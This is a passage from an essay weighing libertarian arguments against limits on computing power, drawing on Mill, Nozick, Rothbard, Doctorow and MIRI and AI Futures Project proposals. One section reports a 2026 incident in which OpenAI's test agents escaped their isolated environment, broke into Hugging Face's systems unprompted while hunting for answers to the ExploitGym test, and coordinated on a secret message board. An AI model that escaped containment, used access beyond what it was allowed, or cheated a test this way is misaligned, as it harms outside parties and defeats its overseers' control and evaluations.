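Whether the rule is narrowly tailored depends on the danger. If the agency is worried about models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, it could require registration only for much larger clusters. Training such a model in three months would take about 3,700 H100s running at 35% of their peak speed, more than 200 times the agency's limit. Starting the register there would spare university laboratories and animation studios. The agency could answer that owners might link small clusters together or that better algorithms will make small clusters dangerous, but it would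 need evidence for either claim. The agency would probably lose with a limit of 16, but it would have a fair chance with a limit in the thousands if it could prove the danger.

### Which measures infringe the right

Premise 2 is most plausible for caps and for a ban on keeping more than a certain number of chips at home. A threshold like the EU's infringes the right only if placing a condition on using a computer infringes it.

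Barkley and Chinault think it does. They object to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. They concede that its thresholds were meant only for the largest developers, but argue that it would still have made computing power something that requires permission. But a duty to report is a much smaller burden than a ban, and anyone who treats both as violations needs a very strong version of premise 1.

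Export controls leave Americans free to use their own computers, but they stop a willing seller from dealing with a willing buyer abroad. Montana's act refers to citizens' rights, but a libertarian who bases the right on property has no obvious reason to deny it to people abroad, who can own computers just as peacefully.

### A computer or unlimited compute

One reply to the libertarian is that a right to own a computer need not include a right to unlimited computing power. American law already limits the power of radio transmissions, another means of communication, and few people feel that these limits have taken away their freedom of speech. Anyone may use a citizens band radio at up to about 4 watts without a personal licence. Amateur radio operators may use up to 1,500 watts on many frequencies, but they must first pass an exam.

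A limit of 16 H100s would also leave owners plenty of freedom to think and express themselves. The chips would have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, at 80 gigabytes each, which is enough to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The owner could write and program with the model all day. Training a new model of that size on those chips would take centuries even without a legal limit, so the limit would mainly take away the owner's freedom to add more chips.

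A libertarian can answer that radio use is limited because one person's signal interferes with another's, while two computing clusters can run side by side without this problem. Nobody limits how many books a person may own. Barkley and Chinault add that the law should punish harmful conduct instead of restricting computing capacity.

This is a good answer to the radio example, but if the government may limit radio power because strong signals harm others, it may also limit compute if large amounts of it endanger others. The dispute is then about premises 3 and 4. The right in premise 1 becomes a presumption in favor of the owner, and the stronger that presumption is, the more evidence the government needs to override it.

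### Do these laws mainly protect data centers?

Critics suspect that right-to-compute laws do more for data centers than for people with computers at home. The Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state laws that override local ones, makes a related complaint in *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026). It warns that most of the bills would hold local governments to a very high legal standard whenever they restrict AI.

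There is some truth to this. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind state agencies and local governments but expressly exempt the General Assembly itself. The James Madison Institute promotes such laws as a way to compete for data centers and their jobs. The Mackinac Center reports that the testimony against Ohio's bill was about data centers' water use.

If a Montana county limited the water a data center may use for cooling, the operator could claim that the limit restricts the intended use of its infrastructure, which the state's Right to Compute Act counts as a computational resource. The county could reply that it is regulating water, or that the data center is a nuisance, but heavy water use isn't always a legal nuisance. The county might win, though a small one could well give up before a court ruled. The act does less for a hobbyist, because the caps and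 chip controls that libertarians fear most would come from the federal government or a treaty, which a state law can't override.

Libertarians can answer that large newspapers benefit most from freedom of the press, yet nobody calls that freedom a sham. Startups and researchers also rent computing power from data centers, so restrictions on data centers can affect them too. A right can therefore be worth having even if big companies like it. But Montana's right is statutory, so the legislature can still repeal or weaken it. A constitutional amendment would give stronger protection, but New Hampshire's House rejected one.

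### Private owners of compute

Private companies can also decide who gets to compute, although the libertarian argument presents the government as the threat to freedom. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers University, makes this point in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* against Meta's chief executive, who had promised to put superintelligence in everyone's hands. She notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. She argues that if a few companies decide how much compute everyone else gets and at what price, ordinary users depend on those companies' goodwill.

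This rests on a different idea of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit sets out in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. A servant is therefore unfree even under a kind master. By this standard, a company that rents all its chips from one supplier is not fully free, even if the supplier treats it well.

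A libertarian would say that a company that refuses to rent out its chips takes nothing from anyone. The customer can go to a competitor or buy a machine, but nobody can opt out of a law. Barkley and Chinault also warn that limits on computing could force people to rely on centralized cloud providers. That is a fair objection to Plan A, which would probably make a small company with two H100s depend on the owner of a licensed data center.

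Goodman wants people to be able to run models without interference from the companies that own the infrastructure. She does not propose limits on compute. Her remedies include a requirement that cloud companies serve customers without discrimination, public computing centers, and disclosure of how much capacity each company has and who gets it. She also suggests that anyone who builds a large data center might have to set aside some of its computing power for nonprofits, local governments and schools.

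A Montana city that made such a set-aside a condition of a building permit could conflict with the Right to Compute Act, because the condition would restrict what the owner may do with the chips. The city would have to show that wider access to computing is a compelling interest in protecting the public, and that it couldn't buy the computing power for the schools instead. It would probably lose. A libertarian would be content with that result, because the chips belong to the company, but Goodman could fairly reply that the Right to Compute Act had kept computing power from the schools.

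## When a risk to others justifies a limit

Few libertarians think that a right to own something includes a right to endanger everyone else with it. Premise 3 of their argument therefore allows a limit on compute if evidence shows a serious risk to other people. Premise 4 is that no one has produced such evidence. The writers libertarians usually cite disagree about how much evidence would be enough.

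### Mill and the sale of poisons

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force on people only to prevent harm to others, never merely for their own good. Philosophers now call this the harm principle. Mill counted probable damage as well as actual damage, but he didn't think either always justifies interference. For example, the winner of a competitive examination hurts the losers, but Mill didn't think the losers had any right to protection from that.

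Mill distrusted prevention more than punishment. Almost anything a person does could make some crime easier, so a government free to prevent crime however it liked could restrict nearly everything. His example was poison, which people buy for honest uses as well as for murder. He thought a ban would be right only if murder were poison's sole use. He also rejected requiring every buyer to bring a doctor's certificate, because that would always make poison more expensive and sometimes make it impossible to get. He preferred that the seller keep a register of each buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would take an honest buyer only a few minutes and would leave a record of a poisoner's purchase.

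A duty to record chip sales, or to notify a regulator of a large training run, resembles Mill's register. The approval that MIRI's draft treaty requires above 10²² FLOP is closer to the doctor's certificate. Mill might also have disliked Alexander's assurance that buyers of home computers would at most pay a tax under Plan A. He wrote that a tax on alcohol meant only to make it harder to get differs from a ban only in degree. (He considered drinking mostly the drinker's own business, so he might have accepted such a tax to protect other people.)

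A register deters poisoners because they expect the police to find them. It does much less to prevent mistakes by a developer who means no harm, and it is useless after a disaster that leaves nobody to investigate. Mill allowed more than a register to prevent accidents. He thought it undeniable in principle that the law may make employers protect workers in dangerous occupations, so he would probably have accepted safety rules for a data center.

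### Nozick and the epileptic driver

Nozick treats rights as boundaries that nobody may cross without the owner's consent, and in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he admits that risk is a problem for this view. If every risk to others violated their rights, nobody could drive a car or run a train, but if no risk did, a man could play Russian roulette on a stranger and claim to have done nothing wrong whenever the gun failed to fire.

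One solution would be to set a cutoff for expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. But natural-rights theorists hold that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so the cutoff could hardly be higher than a penny. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a person has an expected cost of one penny. So a training run with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone would violate everyone's rights, and nobody can measure a chance that small. Nozick found it hard to imagine any principled place to draw the line.

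He considers three policies for a risky act. The law could forbid it, allow it if whoever does it pays anyone harmed, or allow it if they pay everyone exposed to the risk. Forbidding it makes most sense when no payment could make up for the harm, or when people would live in fear of the act even if they knew they would be paid. For example, someone who hears that a stranger may break their arm next month, and will pay $2,000 if he does, will still spend the month afraid.

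However, people who forbid a risky act may owe compensation to the person they restrict. An epileptic might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Nozick argues that if other people ban him from driving for their own safety, they should make up for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis, because almost everyone drives and the ban leaves him worse off than normal. They owe nothing to the man playing Russian roulette. Nor do they owe anything to a manufacturer who wants to use a dangerous process because it is more profitable, since he has other ways to make money and the ban leaves him no worse off than anyone else.

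On this view, a government that took away ordinary computers to reduce a risk would have to compensate their owners. But it would owe an AI company nothing for blocking its most profitable training run, provided the run was dangerous enough to forbid. Nozick's principle also discourages frivolous bans. If the owners would lose more than the public would gain from the extra safety, the public won't be willing to compensate them, and the ban shouldn't go ahead.

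### Rothbard and weapons nobody can aim

Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted to abolish the state, thought Nozick had conceded far too much. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) quotes Rothbard's 1977 reply that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". Warren, a philosopher at Stanford, largely agrees. He argues that people may use force against an aggressive act, such as a robber breaking into a house, but not against an act that merely makes aggression more likely, such as known robbers meeting for pizza.

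Training an AI model is not aggression by that test. But Warren concedes in a footnote that his approach would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, and training a model whose abilities nobody can fully predict looks a lot like a dangerous experiment. He also notes that natural-rights theorists disagree about imminent catastrophe, and gives the example of a Professor Evil who builds a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Nozick left open whether rights can be overridden in such cases.

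In *War, Peace, and the State*, Rothbard (1963) started from the rule that violence is legitimate only against someone who has committed violence. A person can aim a bow or a rifle at an aggressor alone, but not a nuclear bomb. Rothbard concluded that the very existence of such weapons "must be condemned", and he called nuclear disarmament the highest political good of the time. Mises Wire, a libertarian website, notes that he defended private ownership of defensive arms on the same principle.

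Not all libertarians agree. The Voluntaryist's *From Slingshot to Nukes* describes the writer Vin Suprynowicz's view that individuals may own even weapons of mass destruction. He reasons that since the American government has nuclear weapons, it must have got the right to them from its citizens. Rothbard's followers could reply that citizens have no such right, so the government can't have got it from them.

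A chip is much more like a rifle than a bomb. Its owner can use it to edit film, and even someone who uses it for crime can choose a victim. Rothbard's argument therefore doesn't justify a limit on chips as such. It could justify a ban on an AI system that nobody can control, because its makers, like a bomber pilot, couldn't confine the damage to the guilty. Anyone who uses his argument to defend a compute cap has to show that nobody could control the models above the cap.

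The essay also contains an argument against broad limits. Rothbard imagines that Smith has robbed Jones, and insists that Jones may not harm bystanders or take their property to catch Smith. A government that confiscates a harmless owner's chips because somebody else might misuse theirs is doing roughly what Rothbard says Jones may not do.

### Paying for harm afterwards

Many libertarians would rather let people use computing power freely and make them pay for any harm they do. Liability costs harmless owners nothing, and a court can judge an actual injury instead of guessing at a future one, as a regulator must. A company that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them, and its insurer has a reason to check that it does.

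That incentive weakens once the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than $10 million on precautions that would be worth up to $1 billion to society. If the harm were human extinction, no one would be left to sue or to pay damages.

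The law could require insurance, but insurers can also go bankrupt. Nozick recognized the problem of people who can neither pay for the risks they impose nor insure against them. He thought a society that banned every act whose risks people couldn't cover would hardly be free, because so many ordinary acts add some risk. But he also asked why some people should have to bear the costs of others' freedom. A limit set in advance is easiest to defend when the worst outcome would cause far more damage than anyone could pay for.

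Liability can also fail when each victim loses very little. Nozick gives the example of a polluter who costs every American 20 cents. Nobody would sue over that alone, so he suggests group lawsuits. These could work for many harms from AI, such as small frauds against millions of people, but not for harms that money can't repair.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented recent case of AI agents harming outsiders involves a very large developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. The main model involved was an unreleased research model, comparable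 in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. One Hugging Face employee was struck by how cautiously an agent had mapped out what it could do. OpenAI then asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. Their 91-page analysis covered only the week from 7 to 13 July and focused on a secret message board where the agents coordinated the attack (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

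Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The models had also accessed other companies' systems.

Premise 4 is therefore too broad. One company's software entered another company's property without permission, which even Rothbard would call a violation. But the incident is weak evidence for a cap on training. Hugging Face could identify who had harmed it, and OpenAI could afford to pay, so liability had a fair chance of working. The failures were in isolating the tests and responding to warnings, and a law could require large developers to do both properly without limiting how much computing power they use.

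The incident is even weaker evidence for a limit on small owners, because a hobbyist could not have trained a model of that scale at home. The danger from small owners would grow if somebody published a model with similar hacking skills. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos have hacking abilities that worried the US government or Anthropic itself. In his essay on chip rules, Alexander expects open-weight models to match them within 6 to 12 months if trends hold. Someone with a few H100s might then run such a model without safeguards. A limit on chips would reduce how many copies they could run, but a limit on training would not stop them from running a model they had already downloaded.

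### MIRI's unequal errors

MIRI doesn't think a government should wait for proof of danger before setting a limit. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, concedes that something would be lost if individuals could keep no more than about eight H100s unmonitored. But nine would cost at least $270,000, so a limit that is too low would hold back only a few people with interesting projects, while if the limit is too high, the page says, "everyone dies". It argues that humanity shouldn't try to find out exactly how large a data center can get before it becomes dangerous.

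Engineers reason in much the same way when they build a bridge stronger than their calculations require. The argument can be written as an inequality. If p is the chance that a stricter limit would prevent a catastrophe, H the harm of the catastrophe and B the cost of the stricter limit, then the limit is worthwhile when

p × H > B

Suppose a limit of eight costs 10,000 owners $50,000 each, or $500 million in total, and each of 8 billion deaths is valued at $10 million. The limit is then worthwhile if p, the probability that it prevents those deaths, is above about one in 160 million, and no study could show that p is lower than that.

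Critics reply that a speculative catastrophe could justify almost any restriction this way. If a ban on gaming cards cost 100 million owners $1,000 each, the same calculation would justify it whenever p exceeded one in 800,000, and no study could show that p is below that either. A libertarian can also argue that strict control of computers might slightly raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship, which is just as hard to measure.

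MIRI can answer that it doesn't rely on a tiny chance, because it considers catastrophe likely if developers continue. But it needs evidence that the danger depends on the number of chips it wants to limit. Eight H100s would take more than a century to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and a hundred would still take about nine years. These times are good evidence that eight are safe with today's methods, but they don't show that nine, or even a hundred, are dangerous. The case for such a low limit depends mainly on how much algorithms might improve.

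The same page acknowledges that AI won't always need enormous computing power. Researchers could study existing models and find algorithms efficient enough to evade monitoring, so the page also calls for a ban on research. This makes the limit a much heavier burden than "a few people are hampered" suggests. Being forbidden to investigate or publish an idea is more like losing Bernstein's freedom to publish his encryption program than like losing a ninth chip. MIRI's cap on training would also deny everyone the benefits of newer models.

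In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander responds differently to people who call the benefits of Plan A speculative. He points out that technology companies have gained outsized power before, and says anyone who rejects the plan should explain how else to prevent this. The challenge is fair, but it defends Plan A as a way to spread power and doesn't make extinction any less speculative. Alexander also expects governments to adopt the strictest rules only once the danger is obvious. Waiting until then would satisfy premise 3, but MIRI fears it would be too late.

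Before a government limits computing power for AI, it should at least have evidence that the danger grows with computing power and a reason to think that milder rules wouldn't be enough. Demanding conclusive proof that AI would cause extinction would be unreasonable, since only the extinction itself could provide it.

### Four hard cases

A single gaming card at home would need centuries to reach MIRI's cap on training, and its owner can harm others with it only in ways that the criminal law already covers. Mill would find too little danger to justify even a register, and Nozick would require compensation for taking away something so ordinary. Plan A's possible future cap on consumer chips is harder to judge because the worry is about millions of cards together. Nozick thought that many harmless acts could add up to a serious risk, but that banning all of them would be unnecessarily strict.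 If a cap made ordinary computers much more expensive, his principle would suggest compensating buyers, whereas Plan A might tax them.

Nine H100s in a garage would break the limit of eight in MIRI's book but not the limit of 16 in its draft treaty. They could perform 10²² FLOP in about five weeks and 10²⁴ in about ten years. Hardly anyone owns such a machine, so Nozick would probably not require compensation for a ban if the risk were serious enough to justify one, but on present evidence it isn't. Advocates of a limit could say that inspectors can't let every garage keep nine chips, because someone might spread a large cluster over a hundred garages. That would restrict a harmless owner because of what others might do, which Rothbard objected to. A register would help inspectors find a cluster hidden this way while letting the owner keep all nine chips.

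If a thousand people with gaming cards pooled their computers, they could in theory reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five and a half months. If their slow home internet connections wasted 90% of the capacity, the run would take four and a half years. No single member does anything dangerous, and removing one card would barely change the total, so a ban on each member's card would be hard to defend. But unlike Nozick's scattered polluters, the members are working on a common project, and somebody has to organize it. A law could require the organizer to report the run once its total compute passed a threshold, without restricting anyone's computer. Liability would be a poor substitute, since the members might live in dozens of countries and have little money. An outright ban on pooling would still need evidence that such groups can build something dangerous.

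A company that rents 50,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week and 10²⁶ in a little over two months. It doesn't own the chips, so its claim to use them rests more on freedom of contract than on property. It may also own too little to compensate the victims of a disaster. Duties are justified here. Mill would accept safety rules for a dangerous trade, and Nozick would not require compensation for stopping the company from running a process that endangered its neighbors. The Hugging Face incident shows that even a well-funded developer can lose control of its agents during a test, so duties to notify the regulator, isolate tests and carry insurance address a risk that has already caused harm.

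The government would need stronger evidence to cap the same company's computing power. It would have to show that models above the cap could cause harm too large for anyone to pay for, and that testing and isolation couldn't make them safe enough. The July break-in can't establish that, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and missed the warnings.

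## Whether limits would spread to ordinary computers

One gaming card at home is harmless now because training a dangerous model takes far more compute than the card can supply. A libertarian may doubt that this will last. Once a government has inspectors, a register of chips and a law that permits limits, it needs only an amendment to extend the limits to home computers. Advocates of limits would have a reason to extend them if ordinary machines became able to train dangerous models, and some admit that this could happen.

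### Falling compute requirements

Developers keep getting the same ability out of less compute through better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods. Estimates of how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed a factor of about four in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). Aaron Scher suggested a much higher rate in a forum post at the end of 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

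The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text, which mostly reflects pre-training. Scher compared scores on tests of ability, so his figure includes gains from post-training. He also looked only at how much compute later developers need to match what a leading model could already do. These developers have an advantage because they can train a small model on a big one's answers without counting the big one's compute as their own. Some may also tune their models to the tests.

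Gains at a large scale also may not carry over to a small one, such as a hobbyist working with one card. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho's study implied for 2012 to 2023. Their small-scale experiments, together with results from other papers, explained less than a factor of 100. Most of the rest came from a change in model design whose benefit grows with the amount of compute used. They concluded that small models had improved far more slowly than people assumed.

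The effect on home computers is easy to calculate if the gains do carry over. The gaming card assumed earlier performs about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, or roughly 1/4,500 of 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today comes within the card's yearly output after t years, where

t = log(4,500) / log(g)

That gives about 7.7 years at 3x a year and 3.7 years at 10x. The table adds a more demanding result and a set of 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let someone keep unmonitored. All the figures assume that the hardware stays the same.

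| Compute the result takes today | Machine running for a year | Wait at 3x a year | Wait at 10x | Wait at 60x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | One gaming card | 7.7 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 16 H100s | 3.7 years | 1.8 years | 1 year |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | One gaming card | 11.9 years | 5.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 16 H100s | 7.9 years | 3.8 years | 2.1 years |

Better hardware would shorten the wait. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year, so the same money buys about 1.4 times as much performance each year. If gaming cards improved at that rate, the wait would fall from 7.7 years to about 5.8.

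The last column is a poor forecast for home computers, because 60x a year is the rate for companies that copy a larger model's abilities using data-center chips with far more memory than a gaming card. Even the 3x column is right only if a trend from large models holds for small ones through another 4,500-fold improvement. But the libertarian objection doesn't depend on an exact date, because a limit that tracks a fixed level of danger has to keep falling if the trend continues at all.

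Scher and colleagues say this themselves. At 3x a year, the smallest chip cluster that inspectors must watch also shrinks by a factor of three each year. It would go from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years, and to one gaming card in about four. This is sooner than in the table because MIRI set its limit with a wide safety margin. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these machines, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

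### Training on scattered machines

Small machines could also matter sooner if people could combine them. In a data center, thousands of chips exchange corrections after every small step of training, and home internet connections are much too slow for this. Newer methods let each group of chips train separately and combine results only occasionally. In a 2023 experiment called DiLoCo, researchers at Google DeepMind split the training of a small language model among eight groups of chips. This cut communication about 500-fold, and the model was as good as one trained the usual way.

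That is still a long way from training a leading model on home computers. Gaming cards have less memory than AI chips, and their owners switch them off.

Training spread across many sites is a bigger threat to an exemption for small owners than to gamers. A thousand sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three weeks if the slow links between them didn't slow the training. MIRI's draft already forbids owners to combine their chips in this way. But inspectors will find the ban hard to enforce if they don't monitor small sites, and they might well ask for a lower limit.

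### Limits on research

MIRI wants to avoid restricting home computers by stopping the progress that would make them dangerous. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose therefore bans research that leads toward superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect. They think sudden advances are a problem as well as steady improvement. The transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and another jump like that could come with little warning. Somebody might also find a different approach to AI that hardly needs large computers.

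They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could enforce the ban through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that anyone training a medium-sized model used only approved methods. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

The proposal would restrict some tens of thousands of researchers so that nobody has to inspect everyone else's computers. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they say they aren't excited about it. This is a large concession to the liberty objection, because it means that a limit on chips would have to spread to smaller computers unless research were limited too. If a researcher in a country outside the agreement published an efficient algorithm, the members would have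 to start monitoring small computers or accept that their limit no longer worked.

Plan A, set out in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, takes nearly the opposite view of research. Under the plan, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public, while American and Chinese regulators ban only the most dangerous lines of work. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* does favor slower improvement in algorithms, because nobody can make people forget a discovery.

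A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this wouldn't be enough. He expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm that gives superhuman ability on modest hardware, and he wanted the government to restrict what they tell one another, as it does with nuclear weapons. One of Plan A's authors replied that restricting speech is generally bad and would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to the stricter version if there were political will and a way to limit the harm. Libertarians who worry that limits would spread could reasonably quote that reply.

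*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also criticizes the plan for having no procedure for deciding what to ban. The omission matters because a power to ban dangerous research is easy to expand if nobody has said what counts as dangerous or who decides.

### Limits on open-weight models

Plan A would also stop large companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers can't recall a published model and that users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. It also says that open-weight models enable breakthrough research and give more people access to powerful tools.

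Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their methods instead of their finished models. The AI Futures Project argues in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that this is safer, because training the refusals out of a finished model takes far less compute than building an unrestricted one from published code. It adds that outsiders can check code and training data for hidden flaws more easily than they can check billions of parameters. A commenter who studies models said he would rather have the parameters. One of the plan's authors then acknowledged that most of the training data would stay in a closed database, which only AI systems could fully audit.

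In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom, though he thinks it may be a small one. The latest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and if a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, few companies will want to give one away. Nobody would search private computers for older models. He reports that the forecasters expect about ten companies in three to six countries to each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035, so users would have a choice of suppliers. Alexander is less confident, and worries that a government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish methods.

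People at home would also find published methods a poor substitute, because they have no data center to use them in. Their computers would work as before, but they would depend on a company for any new model of that kind. Of all the limits that MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose, this one seems the most likely to affect ordinary computer users, even though it includes no rules about their hardware.

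A government might go further and try to control which existing models people run. Scher and colleagues warn that if somebody trains a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, limits on training will no longer be enough, and that controlling its use would take more invasive measures. They use this to argue for stopping early. It also means that the later a limit comes, the more likely it is to involve people's own computers.

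### Doctorow's disobedient computer

Long before anyone proposed a compute cap, the writer Cory Doctorow (2011) explained what controlling people's computers would involve. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' conference in Berlin, he treated the fight over copying software and music as the first round of a longer fight over general-purpose computers. He said that lawmakers usually ask whether a rule will work and what else it will affect. They can ban hands-free phones in cars because a car without one is still a car, but they wouldn't regulate wheels to stop bank robbers, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers.

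Doctorow argued that a computer is like the wheel, a general-purpose tool, although lawmakers tend to treat it like the car. A computer can run any program, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those the law forbids. The nearest thing is an ordinary computer with extra software that watches what the owner does and blocks the forbidden programs. The owner would remove that software if she could, so it has to be hidden from her or resist her commands. Doctorow's example was Sony, which put hidden software on 6 million music CDs. The software detected and stopped attempts to copy the music, and it made the computer misreport which programs were running.

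Doctorow also thought that such controls fail and then expand, because each failure looks like a reason for a stricter rule. When people find a way around a lock, lawmakers ban telling others how to do it, and then ban hosting the instructions. He admitted, though, that some future programs would alarm even him.

His argument is strong against any rule on what a home computer may calculate. A ban on running a downloaded model would need the kind of computer he describes, because regulators can't tell from outside whether a machine is running a model or a game. Nvidia tried something similar for commercial reasons in 2021, when it sold a gaming card that detected the calculations for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed them by half. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by 2022 outside programmers had found a way around it on similar cards.

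But Doctorow's argument has much less force against a rule on how many chips someone may own. An inspector can count chips without knowing what they do, and owners keep control of their computers. Whether his argument applies to Plan A's possible redesign of consumer chips depends on the method. A maker could leave out the fast connections that let many chips work together, as a carmaker could leave out the phone. Or it could make a chip that checks whether its owner is training a model, and then his argument would apply. A government that promised to use only the first method would answer much of his objection.

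Plan A calls for data-center chips that either government could switch off against their owners' wishes. The owners would be large companies, not people at home, but the same software would then be available to anyone who wanted to put it in a laptop.

### Krier and the power of the state

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, is more worried about what governments would do with the monitoring. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, quotes his criticism. Krier accepts that it is bad for a few companies to have too much power, but says states were behind most of the horrors of the past. He objects to "network taps", which would let inspectors check the data going in and out of a data center, and to a power to shut down 90% of training compute. He thinks these checks are meant to catch countries that break the deal, and do little to stop a government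 from abusing its new powers.

The AI Futures Project replies that the American government already has those powers. It can see what happens in a data center. The president can take control of a company's production under the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defense, or use export controls to stop the company from releasing a model. As a recent example, Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable and let it return only after Anthropic promised more safeguards. The project says the taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments would learn what only the American government can find out today.

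This is a good answer about secret projects. If the US and Chinese governments can both see what every large data center is training, neither can easily build a superintelligence to use against its own people. The answer is less convincing about ordinary repression. Monitoring equipment already running in a data center is different from a legal power to inspect it, just as a camera in every hall is different from a power to search houses. Foreign inspectors also would not help a dissident whom both governments wanted to silence.

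The forecasters can point out that Plan A would give users more privacy in one respect than they have now, because it would require consumer AI services to keep no record of their conversations. Alexander contrasts this with the present, when a company's staff may read a conversation and debate whether to call the police, as OpenAI's staff did in the case of a user who later killed eight people in Canada.

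In the discussion below the reply, one of the plan's authors conceded that it "does involve governments into AI more than the status quo" and that this is a downside for anyone who expects governments to handle it badly. Scher and colleagues make a similar concession about MIRI's agreement, which includes tracking researchers as well as chips. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards. Both groups think the alternative is worse, since one to ten people might control a superintelligence if companies carry on as they are. That argument is weaker for someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely, because they would be accepting more state power to prevent a concentration of company power that they don't expect.

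### Xanax and cold tablets

Alexander thinks the fear of surveillance ignores how governments already regulate other goods. In Astral Codex Ten, he points to controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall, which can be addictive. Their manufacturers and the pharmacies that buy them register with the government and submit to inspections. Pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. Alexander, a psychiatrist, finds the system extremely annoying because it causes a lot of paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, and he doesn't think the rules have turned America into a dystopia.

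Alexander separates the direct cost of a rule from the powers that governments gain by enforcing it. The ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning, street searches and dogs at airports. He expects chip rules to work more like the rules for Xanax, because large companies own the few chip factories. He estimates that Plan A would move chipmaking from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. A chip expert he asked thought it would move from the 20th to the 95th.

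The comparison works for factories and data centers but is less reassuring about homes, because the rules for Xanax also apply to patients. A pharmacist records the sale, and having the pills without a prescription is a crime. Plan A has no such rules for laptop buyers, so the medicine rules are stricter in this respect than the plan Alexander is defending.

Drug rules have also spread to an ordinary product. Pseudoephedrine is a common ingredient of cold tablets, and people can turn it into methamphetamine. Congress left it on open shelves for years, but a law signed in 2006 put it behind the counter. Buyers now have to show identification, sign a logbook and keep to daily and monthly limits. A libertarian should expect similar rules for gaming cards if people could turn them into something dangerous. The pseudoephedrine rules are fairly mild, close to the poison register that Mill preferred,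 and people with colds can still buy the tablets. But such rules probably wouldn't be enough for gaming cards if the danger were an AI that could kill everyone, which is a far greater harm than a batch of methamphetamine can do.

### When a desktop counted as a supercomputer

The best historical test is the United States' restrictions on computer exports during the 1990s. They applied to what the government called supercomputers, and later high-performance computers, because foreign militaries could use them to design nuclear weapons and break codes. The government measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a unit similar to FLOP/s. In 1994 it raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The next year it sorted countries into four groups. The table gives the speeds above which an exporter needed a licence to ship to the third group,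 about 50 countries that included China, India, Israel and Russia.

| Announced | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
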